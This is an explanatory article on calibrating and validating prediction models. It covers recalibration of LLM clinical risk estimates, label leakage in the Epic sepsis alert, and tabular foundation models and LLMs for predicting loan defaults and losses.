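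Older LLMs show this in an extreme form. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) asked two of them whether hospital patients had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure, and took the probabilities from the models' scores for the answer letters. Every probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and 11% had heart failure. Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.07 on sepsis to 0.25 on heart failure because heart failure was rarer. The models also couldn't rank the patients by risk.

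In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs, including GPT-4o, on 31 datasets from medicine, finance and other fields. The LLMs often ranked cases well but gave probabilities that were all too high or all too low for a given task, a result closer to MedJev's case.

MedJev's results on medical exam questions support the same explanation. Its ECE is between 0.03 and 0.06 on three multiple-choice sets, where each question has one right answer by design and there is no local rate to get wrong. Doctors also overestimate risks. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, 553 clinicians estimated the chance that a described patient had pneumonia before any test. Their median estimate was 80%, an LLM's was 72%, and the reference range was 25% to 42%.

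The ward could try writing its death rate into the prompt. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and a related experiment suggests that it would be unreliable. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave an LLM the same intensive-care data and an earlier risk estimate for the patient, set to five values from 10% to 90%. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the LLM's new estimate by 26 points on average, but in about 30% of cases the new estimate fell at one or more of the steps. An earlier estimate for one patient isn't a base rate, but the LLM has to combine either number with the evidence, and the ward can do that arithmetic more reliably itself.

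### Correcting the probabilities with two numbers

Suppose a model's probabilities suit a population in which 30% of patients die, and it gives a patient a 60% risk in a hospital where 2% die. The correction works on odds:

1. The patient's odds of death are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5.
2. The base-rate odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429 in the assumed population and 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 in the hospital.
3. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.0204 / 0.429, or 1/21.
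4. The corrected odds are 1.5 / 21 = 0.071, which is a probability of 0.071 / 1.071, or about 6.7%.

The patient still has more than three times the average risk, but a 6.7% risk would lead to very different decisions than a 60% risk. The calculation uses Bayes' rule and is exact if patients who die have the same mix of characteristics in both populations, and so do survivors, so that only the death rate differs.

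Dividing the odds by 21 is the same as subtracting 3.04 from the log-odds. Platt scaling, the correction that Lee and colleagues used, allows for a second kind of error as well:

p' = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)

The number *b* moves all the risks up or down, and *a* changes how far apart they are. If *a* is below 1, the original predictions were too extreme. In the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is −3.04. Staff on a real ward don't know the death rate implicit in the LLM's predictions, so they fit both numbers by logistic regression on patients whose outcomes are known. The formula has the same form as MedJev's built-in rescaling but uses local values instead of universal ones.

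Sometimes a model's risk estimates need little correction except for the base rate. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) reports a fit with *a* = 1.005 and *b* = −1.569 for an LLM-based diabetes screening system. The fit multiplies everyone's predicted odds by about 0.21 and lowers the average predicted risk from 21.3% to 6.0%, which matches the share of people who developed diabetes within a year.

Recalibration can't change the ranking as long as *a* is positive. If one patient has a higher *p* than another, the first also has the higher logit. Multiplying both logits by a positive number and adding *b* keeps them in order, and so does the sigmoid. This is why MedJev's AUROC for death is 0.926 both before and after. (A negative *a* would reverse the ranking, and a fit that produced one would be a sign that something had gone badly wrong.)

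Platt scaling has only two parameters, which helps when labels are scarce. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), it improved the calibration of three cancer survival models. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve, did not help, probably because about 360 training cases were too few for it.

Lee and colleagues report in their summary that 50 to 200 labelled cases reduced the ECE for death to 0.007. In their detailed results, however, the ECE for death is about 0.03 with 50 labels, and with 200 it ranges from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes/no outcomes, so 0.007 probably took more than 200. An ECE of 0.03 is also easy to reach for such a rare event, since predicting zero risk for every patient would give an ECE of 0.026. Fifty admissions contain about one death on average, and roughly a third of random samples that size would contain none. The number of deaths is therefore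 a better guide than the number of patients to whether a ward has enough data to recalibrate.

The same experiment shows roughly how many labels a locally trained model needs to catch up with an LLM. XGBoost matched MedJev's AUROC with about 100 labels for admission predicted two hours after arrival, and about 200 for admission predicted at triage. For long stays, a logistic regression on the words in the record needed about 200. Matching MedJev on readmission took about 1,000, and for death neither method caught up within 1,000. So the ward with 500 labelled patients should probably train its own model to predict admissions, and recalibrate the LLM to predict deaths. Matching a stronger LLM than MedJev would presumably take more labels.

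### How zero-shot MedJev is

Lee and colleagues call MedJev zero-shot because it had no labelled examples of these tasks. But the notes they used to adapt it come from MIMIC-IV-Note, which covers the same Boston hospital as the test data. They kept test patients out of the data for XGBoost and recalibration but don't report whether they also kept them out of the notes, so some may have been in MedJev's training text. This is a serious gap because a discharge summary usually shows whether the patient survived.

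Memorized patients probably raised MedJev's scores only slightly. Qwen3.5-9B, without the extra training, has an AUROC of 0.899 for predicting death, so memorization could account for at most 0.027 of MedJev's AUROC, and some of that gain may come from OpenJev's training instead. Memorized notes should also have improved admission predictions, yet MedJev does slightly worse on those than Qwen3.5-9B. Comparing the test patients with the list of patients in the notes would show whether any appear in both.

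MedJev overestimated the hospital's death rate twelvefold, even though it had been trained on the hospital's notes. It was "zero-shot" only in the sense that it was trained without labels.

### Training on outcomes

Unlike recalibration, the method in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, May 2026) changes the LLM itself. The researchers used notes from 702 admissions in the older Boston database and cut each record at a random point. A second LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the notes before the cut and wrote questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. It then answered them from the later notes, producing 6,900 labelled questions.

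They used 6,400 of these to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, an open LLM, with LoRA. For each question the model produced four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and training rewarded those that gave the actual outcome a high probability. The other 500 questions were the test. The last column, worked out from the published ratios, counts how many of each model's 50 highest-risk predictions came true:

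| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Came true, of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 24.8% | 0.1996 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b, not fine-tuned | 0.1994 | 0.127 | 0.699 | 32 |
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | 0.1457 | 0.042 | 0.795 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.1453 | 0.040 | 0.799 | 42 |

Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b ranked the cases moderately well, but its calibration was so poor that its Brier score was no better than that from predicting 24.8% for every case. Fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking. It raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, which recalibration alone could not have done.

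Turtel and colleagues' model tied with GPT-5, although they write that theirs is slightly better. The two models differ by one prediction in the top 50, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the 500 test questions come from only about 50 admissions, at about ten questions each. A tie still matters to a hospital that wants to run an open model on its own computers, though nobody systematically checked Gemini's labels by hand.

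Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-5's low ECE without local training seems to contradict MedJev's results. The event happened in about 27% of GPT-5's test questions, whereas only 2.6% of MedJev's patients died, so a tendency towards middling probabilities raises GPT-5's ECE much less. GPT-5's test also mixes many kinds of event, so the model could overestimate the risk of death and underestimate the chance of a blood transfusion and still have a good ECE overall. Turtel and colleagues didn't try two-parameter recalibration on either untrained model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in calibration required fine-tuning.

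### What recalibration cannot repair

Platt scaling uses only the model's score, so two patients with the same score always get the same corrected risk. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are on dialysis. If 30% of the dialysis patients and 5% of the others die, there are 60 + 40 = 100 deaths. The prediction matches the overall death rate of 10%, so recalibration leaves it unchanged, even though it is too low for the dialysis patients and too high for the others.

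In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for calibration errors by grouping cases with similar predictors of the outcome and checking the average error in each group. After recalibration, two chest X-ray classifiers had no detectable overall error, but their risk estimates were too high in some groups and too low in others. Specialist scores have the same weakness. APACHE IVa, which American intensive care units use to compare their death rates, predicted more than twice the observed mortality in a low-risk group that made up half of the stays.

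A hospital can fit *a* and *b* separately for each group of patients, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does for each diagnosis. But each group must then include enough deaths to estimate *a* and *b*, and someone has to identify the right groups first.

A correction also goes out of date. If mortality in the example hospital rises from 2% to 4% because it starts taking sicker patients, the patient with a corrected risk of 6.7% should now get 12.7%, but the formula will keep giving 6.7% until someone refits it. On a ward with 100 patients a month, expected deaths would rise from two to four a month, and staff could easily put the increase down to chance for several months.

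Models, including narrow ones, also become miscalibrated when moved to another hospital. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) examines a narrow model built to predict death in intensive care. Recalibrating the model on Boston patients reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) there from at least 0.17 to at most 0.015. With the same correction, its predictions at other hospitals were too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.72 (1 is ideal), compared with 0.84 for gradient boosting.

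Changing an LLM's prompt can have a similar effect. When Zeng and Zhang added the model's own previous estimate to the input, its risk estimates rose by an average of 9.5 points for the same patients. If a ward had fitted *a* and *b* without that extra line, those values would no longer be right once it was added. The ward should refit them whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model.

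Finally, recalibration can't fix a model's poor ranking of patients. On triage admission, it lowers MedJev's ECE to XGBoost's level, but MedJev still puts the wrong patient first in about 25% of pairs, compared with 19% for XGBoost. Numerical data may be a particular weakness of this type of model. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Jev rivals leading LLMs on medical text but gets only 36% to 39% of answers right on tasks based on measurements, where the best LLM gets 58%. Both bad ranking and badly scaled probabilities can lower accuracy, so recalibration might recover part of the loss. A ward can check how well a model ranks its own patients by computing the AUROC before fitting *a* and *b*.

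## A sepsis alert that failed outside its tests

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published this kind of check on it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious.

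Epic's sepsis alert uses a narrow model, so its failures should have been predictable if narrow models fail in predictable ways. Epic built the model from the records of three health care organisations. It returns a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert if the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) describes the first version as a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

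### The Michigan test

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model. They compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (6.6%). The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 83% of the other stays (its specificity).

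For every 1,000 stays, this works out as follows:

1. About 66 stays involve sepsis and 934 don't.
2. The model catches 33% of the 66, or 22 cases, and misses 44.
3. It raises a false alarm in 17% of the 934, or 159 stays.
4. Staff therefore get alerts for 181 patients, and 22 of these alerts (12%) are right.

Doctors had already treated most of the 22, so the benefit was smaller than that number suggests. In the whole study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

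Epic's spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers hadn't done the required tuning and had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alert would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

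The alert also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools results for about 920,000 patients and reports an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

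### How doctors' suspicions got into the score

Epic's figures may have been accurate for what the company measured. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, and one of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and the researchers differed over the definition and timing of onset. Timing matters because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders.

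Doctors who suspect sepsis often order blood cultures, a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen), antibiotics or fluids before the patient meets the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues found at least one of these early orders in 85% of the sepsis cases they studied.

Suppose the model gives a patient a 2% risk of sepsis, and an antibiotic order multiplies the odds by 4.5 (both numbers are invented). The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.092, the risk becomes 8.4%, and the score passes the threshold of 6. The patient's condition hasn't changed, but the doctor who placed the order now gets an alert because of it. If the patient meets the sepsis criteria an hour later, a test that counts every earlier score will record a successful prediction. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

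Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 Michigan stays. They used each patient's highest score, but changed which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

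The same model on the same patients therefore looks excellent or useless depending on when the researchers stop counting its predictions. The last row is the relevant one if the alert is meant to catch sepsis that doctors haven't noticed.

Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. It dropped by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps 0.06 came from leakage. The method may also understate both models' performance slightly. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far longer to reach a high maximum score. This could explain an AUROC below 0.5.

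In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor blame complex models with unconstrained inputs and write that the antibiotic data would not be available in real use. Both points seem wrong. The alert used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model, and a hospital does have the antibiotic order when the model runs. The order is a problem because it comes after the doctor has started to suspect an infection.

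There is also some evidence that the alerts helped patients. In a randomised study in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff saw the alerts. This is compatible with the Michigan results, because even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert can prompt a pharmacist, or a doctor who has been busy with another patient, to act sooner.

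### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting and relies less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommends training it on each hospital's own data, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus standard. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

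In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it seems to have lost most of the earlier reliance on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

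The false alarms are not. Wong and colleagues picked the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of cases. Converting their results to 1,000 visits, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten, gives:

| Test | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2021 study | 66 | 22 | 44 | 160 |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Second version, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
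| Second version, Emory (Georgia) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Second version, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable, since the 2021 study defined sepsis differently and counted only admitted patients. On the same visits and at the same 60% sensitivity, the old version produced 6 to 13 false alarms for each correct alert and the new one 3 to 7. This is an improvement, but false alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. If 4% of patients have sepsis, even a model with 95% specificity that catches 60% of cases gives two false alarms for each correct alert. Scores for general deterioration have the same problem. Edelson (2024) compared several at a matched sensitivity and found that between 6% and 17% of their alerts were right.

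The table also leaves out some cases. The new model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Some were probably so ill on arrival that no alert was necessary, but counting them all as misses would lower the sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

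The high AUROCs partly reflect which patients were included in the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system, so its scores couldn't affect treatment. Its AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. But 68% of these were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

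Results also depend on whether the model is evaluated once per stay or every hour. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, without local training, at three hospitals near Boston. Using the highest score from each stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for each true one. Checking every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues got much higher AUROCs with repeated predictions, 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local training may explain some of the difference. The method may also contribute, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged results from separate hours of the stay, which gives the model no credit for giving higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

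The two groups also differ on how to handle repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing them for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. This scoring is harsh, since staff who had already received an alert may still have been watching the patient. But the result does mean that a hospital has to test the model together with its alert rules.

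### Doctors' decisions in the definition of sepsis

Doctors' decisions still affect the test after antibiotic orders are removed from the inputs. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated therefore counts as not having sepsis. An alert for this patient counts as a false alarm in the test, even though the hospital bought the model to catch such cases.

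The official onset time may also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Median warning times in the four-system test ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset, so at some hospitals a typical correct alert would arrive hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

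Dutta and colleagues found that part of the original leak may remain. Their version of the model still used data on medication. Limiting the test to scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under Sepsis-3, but limiting it to scores from before the first lactate order reduced AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. But AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same test, so the mix of patients had probably changed, and the drop in AUROC may not come from leakage.

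### What a hospital could have foreseen

The first of the four questions of failure predictability concerns the error rate, and hospitals that relied on Epic's figures for the original model had the wrong one. The model's narrow focus didn't prevent this, because Epic had tested it with a different definition of sepsis and at different hospitals. Epic predicted the second version's performance much better, with an internal AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, close to what outsiders later found. A hospital still can't use another's threshold, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory.

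The direction of the errors was easier to foresee. Anyone who knew that antibiotic orders were an input could have guessed that scores would be too low before a doctor ordered them and would jump afterwards. Epic says its customers' administrators could see the formula and the inputs, so a careful hospital could have spotted this. It is much harder to find such a weakness by inspecting an LLM's billions of weights.

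The settings where the alert performed poorly became known only once hospitals used it. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the first version did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Distribution shift also caused problems. When Covid-19 arrived, alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

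Ward staff would have had trouble noticing the failure. They would see many false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, and an alert that follows a doctor's order looks like a success. Researchers with data on tens of thousands of outcomes found the pattern about three years after the model's release.

The Michigan researchers could test the model because its output was a single stored number. They needed only the scores and the patients' records, not Epic's training data, and Kamran and colleagues could later rescore the model with an earlier cut-off. Sepsis is still harder to verify than death, because it has more than one accepted definition. Dutta and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for one model under three such definitions.

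### Whether an LLM would have the same leak

An LLM given the same record would also have the antibiotic order, and it doesn't need local training to connect antibiotics with infection. Clinical notes make the problem worse, because a doctor may have already written that sepsis is a concern. Dutta and colleagues count extracting a suspicion of infection from notes as an advantage of LLMs. Doing so would probably raise the AUROC, but much of that increase would be worthless in an alert that is supposed to tell doctors something new.

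In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, an LLM's risk estimates tended to follow the earlier estimate in its prompt, which suggests that opinions in an LLM's input influence its predictions. The experiment didn't involve sepsis or treatment orders, so it doesn't show how large this effect would be on a hospital ward.

A hospital could check for this leak with Kamran and colleagues' method, giving the LLM only what was in the record before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate. It could also add an antibiotic order to otherwise identical records and measure how much the risk estimate changes. The leak would be harder to fix in an LLM than in a regression, where a developer can delete the antibiotic column and refit the weights. Clinicians can express suspicion in any wording in their notes, so deleting particular words won't reliably remove it, as with the hints of death in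 Zhu and colleagues' discharge summaries.

Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the prediction is for. MedJev's input for predicting death includes the patient's drugs, so doctors' decisions may contribute to its high AUROC. That is harmless if a manager uses the predictions to plan beds, since the doctors' judgement is useful to a manager who doesn't already know it. If the predictions go to the doctor who prescribed the drugs, the hospital should test the model using only records from before the prescription.

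## Predicting loan defaults and losses

A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, so it can check a default prediction more easily than a hospital can check a sepsis alert. Before lending, the bank wants to know the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period. It also wants to know the loss given default, which is the share of the debt it would then fail to recover, for instance after selling a repossessed car. The expected loss is the product of these two numbers and the amount owed, so a $10,000 loan with a 5% probability of default and a 60% loss given default has an expected loss of $300.

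A bank can refuse its riskiest applicants using only a good ranking, but it also needs accurate default probabilities to estimate the expected losses it uses to set interest rates and reserves. Gradient boosting has usually been the most accurate method for lenders' tabular data, though many banks still use logistic regression, which is easier to explain and check. Both now compete with tabular foundation models, LLMs and models pretrained on payment histories.

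### How a tabular foundation model works

Most current tabular foundation models are prior-data fitted networks, which learn from artificial tables. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, describe the training, which goes roughly like this:

1. A program draws a random rule for how the columns of a table depend on each other. Often the rule is a structural causal model, in which the program calculates each variable from a few others plus random noise.
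2. The program uses the rule to generate a table, including one column to predict.
3. It hides that column in some of the rows. The network receives the complete and incomplete rows together and predicts the hidden values.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the true values more probable, then starts again with a new rule.

Training repeats this for millions of tables. Memorising a table doesn't help because the next one follows a different rule, so the network improves only by getting better at working out a rule from example rows. A bank then gives the trained network its past loans with their outcomes, plus a new applicant, and gets a prediction in one pass, without any change to the network's weights.

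In theory, the ideal prediction is an average over all possible rules, weighted by how well each one fits the bank's loans:

p(default | applicant, past loans) = Σ p(default | applicant, rule) × p(rule | past loans)

Suppose there are only two possible rules, equally likely at first. Under one, 10% of low-income borrowers default, and under the other, 30% do. With no data, the prediction for a low-income applicant is 20%. If the bank's table has ten such borrowers and three defaulted, the second rule becomes about 82% likely and the prediction rises to 26%. Training pushes the network towards the same answer, although the network never does this calculation explicitly.

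The example also shows how the method can fail. If 40% of these borrowers really default, neither rule fits, and the prediction can't go above 30% however many loans the bank adds. Real networks train on a huge variety of rules, but Baesens and colleagues warn that lending data may still differ from the artificial tables. Losses are likely to be a problem because banks tend to recover either almost everything or almost nothing.

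The first such network, TabPFN, handled about 1,000 rows because it compared every row with every other row. Its successor, TabPFN-3, compresses each row first and can handle a million rows of 200 columns.

### A benchmark on loan data

Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets and 27 methods on seven loan-loss datasets. They tuned the conventional models by trying 20 settings for each and used the foundation models without tuning. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a model accounts for, so predicting the average loss for every loan gives an R² of about 0.

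| Model | Defaults, AUROC | Defaults, Brier score | Losses, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.125 | 0.537 |
| TabICLv2, another tabular foundation model | 0.760 | 0.127 | 0.530 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.133 | 0.487 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.135 | 0.451 |
| Mitra, a 2025 tabular foundation model | 0.723 | 0.139 | 0.166 |
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.144 | 0.343 |
| TabPFN, the first version | 0.703 | 0.143 | – |

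TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 default datasets and six of the seven loss datasets. Its lead on defaults is consistent but small. Its AUROC is 0.014 higher, which means that in 1.4 more of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, it ranks the defaulter as riskier. There is an estimated 43% probability that the two models are practically equivalent, meaning within 0.01 AUROC of each other. Pretraining on artificial tables doesn't guarantee a good result, since Mitra came last of all 27 methods on losses and the first TabPFN ranked defaults worse than logistic regression.

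Some details of the comparison may have favoured TabPFN-3. XGBoost scored below a random forest (0.739), an older and simpler tree method, which suggests that 20 settings weren't enough to tune it well. In tables with more than 99 columns, the researchers also replaced the columns with at most 99 weighted sums of them. Boosted trees split on one column at a time, so mixing income with 200 other columns can hide a useful income threshold. TabPFN-3's largest gain over CatBoost on losses, 49.5% in relative terms, came on a dataset with 256 columns and only 594 loans. But the column reduction can't explain all the results, because CatBoost's one win on defaults came on a table with 120 columns, and TabPFN-3's largest relative gain on defaults came on one with 16.

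### Predicted default rates that are slightly too low

TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. The actual default rate averaged about 22%, so roughly 107 defaults occurred for every 100 the model predicted. TabICLv2 underestimated the rate on 13 datasets, and its predictions were 0.68 points too low on average across all 14. Logistic regression's predictions were almost exactly right on average.

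These errors are far smaller than MedJev's overestimates of hospital deaths, probably because a tabular foundation model receives the bank's own loan outcomes as input for every prediction.

CatBoost's predictions were too high by 1.27 points on average but too low on some datasets. These errors partly cancel out in the average, so its typical error is probably larger than 1.27 points. TabPFN-3's errors are easier to plan for because they were always in the same direction. A bank can expect TabPFN-3's predictions to be a little low and correct them with two-parameter recalibration, as a hospital would. Without the correction, the bank would set aside too little money for losses.

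All the average errors on losses were below 0.6 points. These figures compare only averages over whole portfolios. The Brier scores are some evidence that TabPFN-3's individual probabilities are good, but it could still underestimate the risk of the riskiest borrowers.

### Small samples and rare defaults

Baesens and colleagues also tested the models on smaller samples of large datasets, using default settings for every model. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 had an AUROC of 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009. TabPFN-3's advantage on small samples was greater for predicting losses. With 130 defaulted loans, it had an R² of 0.449, compared with 0.325 for CatBoost and 0.169 for linear regression.

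This makes sense because a boosted model has to learn everything from the bank's loans, while the pretrained network was already trained on millions of small tables. For small datasets, the pretrained network is also a better option than either a zero-shot LLM or a specialist trained on too few cases, since it uses whatever labels there are.

In another experiment, the researchers removed defaults from six large datasets until only 0.25% of loans defaulted:

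| Share of loans that default | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost nearly tripled. But the smallest dataset had only about 59 defaults, or 12 in each test portion, so its scores must be noisy. Deleting defaults at random also doesn't recreate a portfolio where defaults are naturally rare, such as loans to large companies, which differ from credit card customers in many other ways. And the scores measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the downward bias gets worse when defaults are rare, which is when a bank has the fewest cases for recalibration.

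### Memorised data and changes over time

Several of the loan default datasets are public, so the answers could have been in a model's pretraining data. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 were trained only on artificial tables, which rules out direct memorisation. Two weaker models were trained on real tables, so Baesens and colleagues checked their published training lists against the benchmark. One list included a vehicle loan dataset, and the other included smaller versions of two default datasets. Neither model did noticeably better on the overlapping datasets.

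Developers may still have picked designs that do well on popular public datasets. This probably matters little here, because TabPFN-3's largest relative gain on defaults came from a lender's private data.

The benchmark's biggest weakness is that it splits every dataset at random, so the test loans come from the same years and economy as the labelled ones. A bank, however, has to predict next year's defaults from past loans. Baesens and colleagues call for tests on later periods and other lenders.

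A change in the economy could make both kinds of model less accurate. In the basic training scheme, the complete and incomplete rows of each artificial table follow the same rule, so the network never trains on rules that change. In a recession, it would keep predicting the default rate of the good years, and its tendency to predict too few defaults would add to the error. CatBoost would have the same problem until the bank retrained it.

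Updating a tabular foundation model is easier, because the bank only has to swap in newer loans. But if the model predicts default within a year, the newest loans with known outcomes are a year old. A random split can't show which model would get worse faster, so the small lead on defaults might not last in a downturn. The lead when there are few loans is larger and more likely to last, though that is also a guess.

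### Language models on LendingClub loans

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested three small LLMs on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. They trained LightGBM on about 317,000 loans made between 2007 and 2016. The LLMs got no training examples, only a list of 21 facts about each loan and a request for the probability of repayment.

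| Model | Parameters | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | – | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| LightGBM and Gemma combined | – | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The AUPRC values look high because repayment counts as the positive outcome and 80% of borrowers repaid, so guessing would score 0.80. Adding Gemma to LightGBM made the predictions worse. AlMarri and colleagues report no calibration measure, so it isn't clear whether these LLMs had the badly scaled probabilities that Ren and colleagues often found.

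Even Gemma's 0.67 probably overstates how well the LLMs assessed risk on their own. Two of the 21 facts are LendingClub's own credit grade, from A to G, and a finer sub-grade, from A1 to G5. An LLM can rank borrowers by the lender's existing risk assessment just by treating A as better than G. The researchers don't report a score for the sub-grade alone, which would be the natural comparison.

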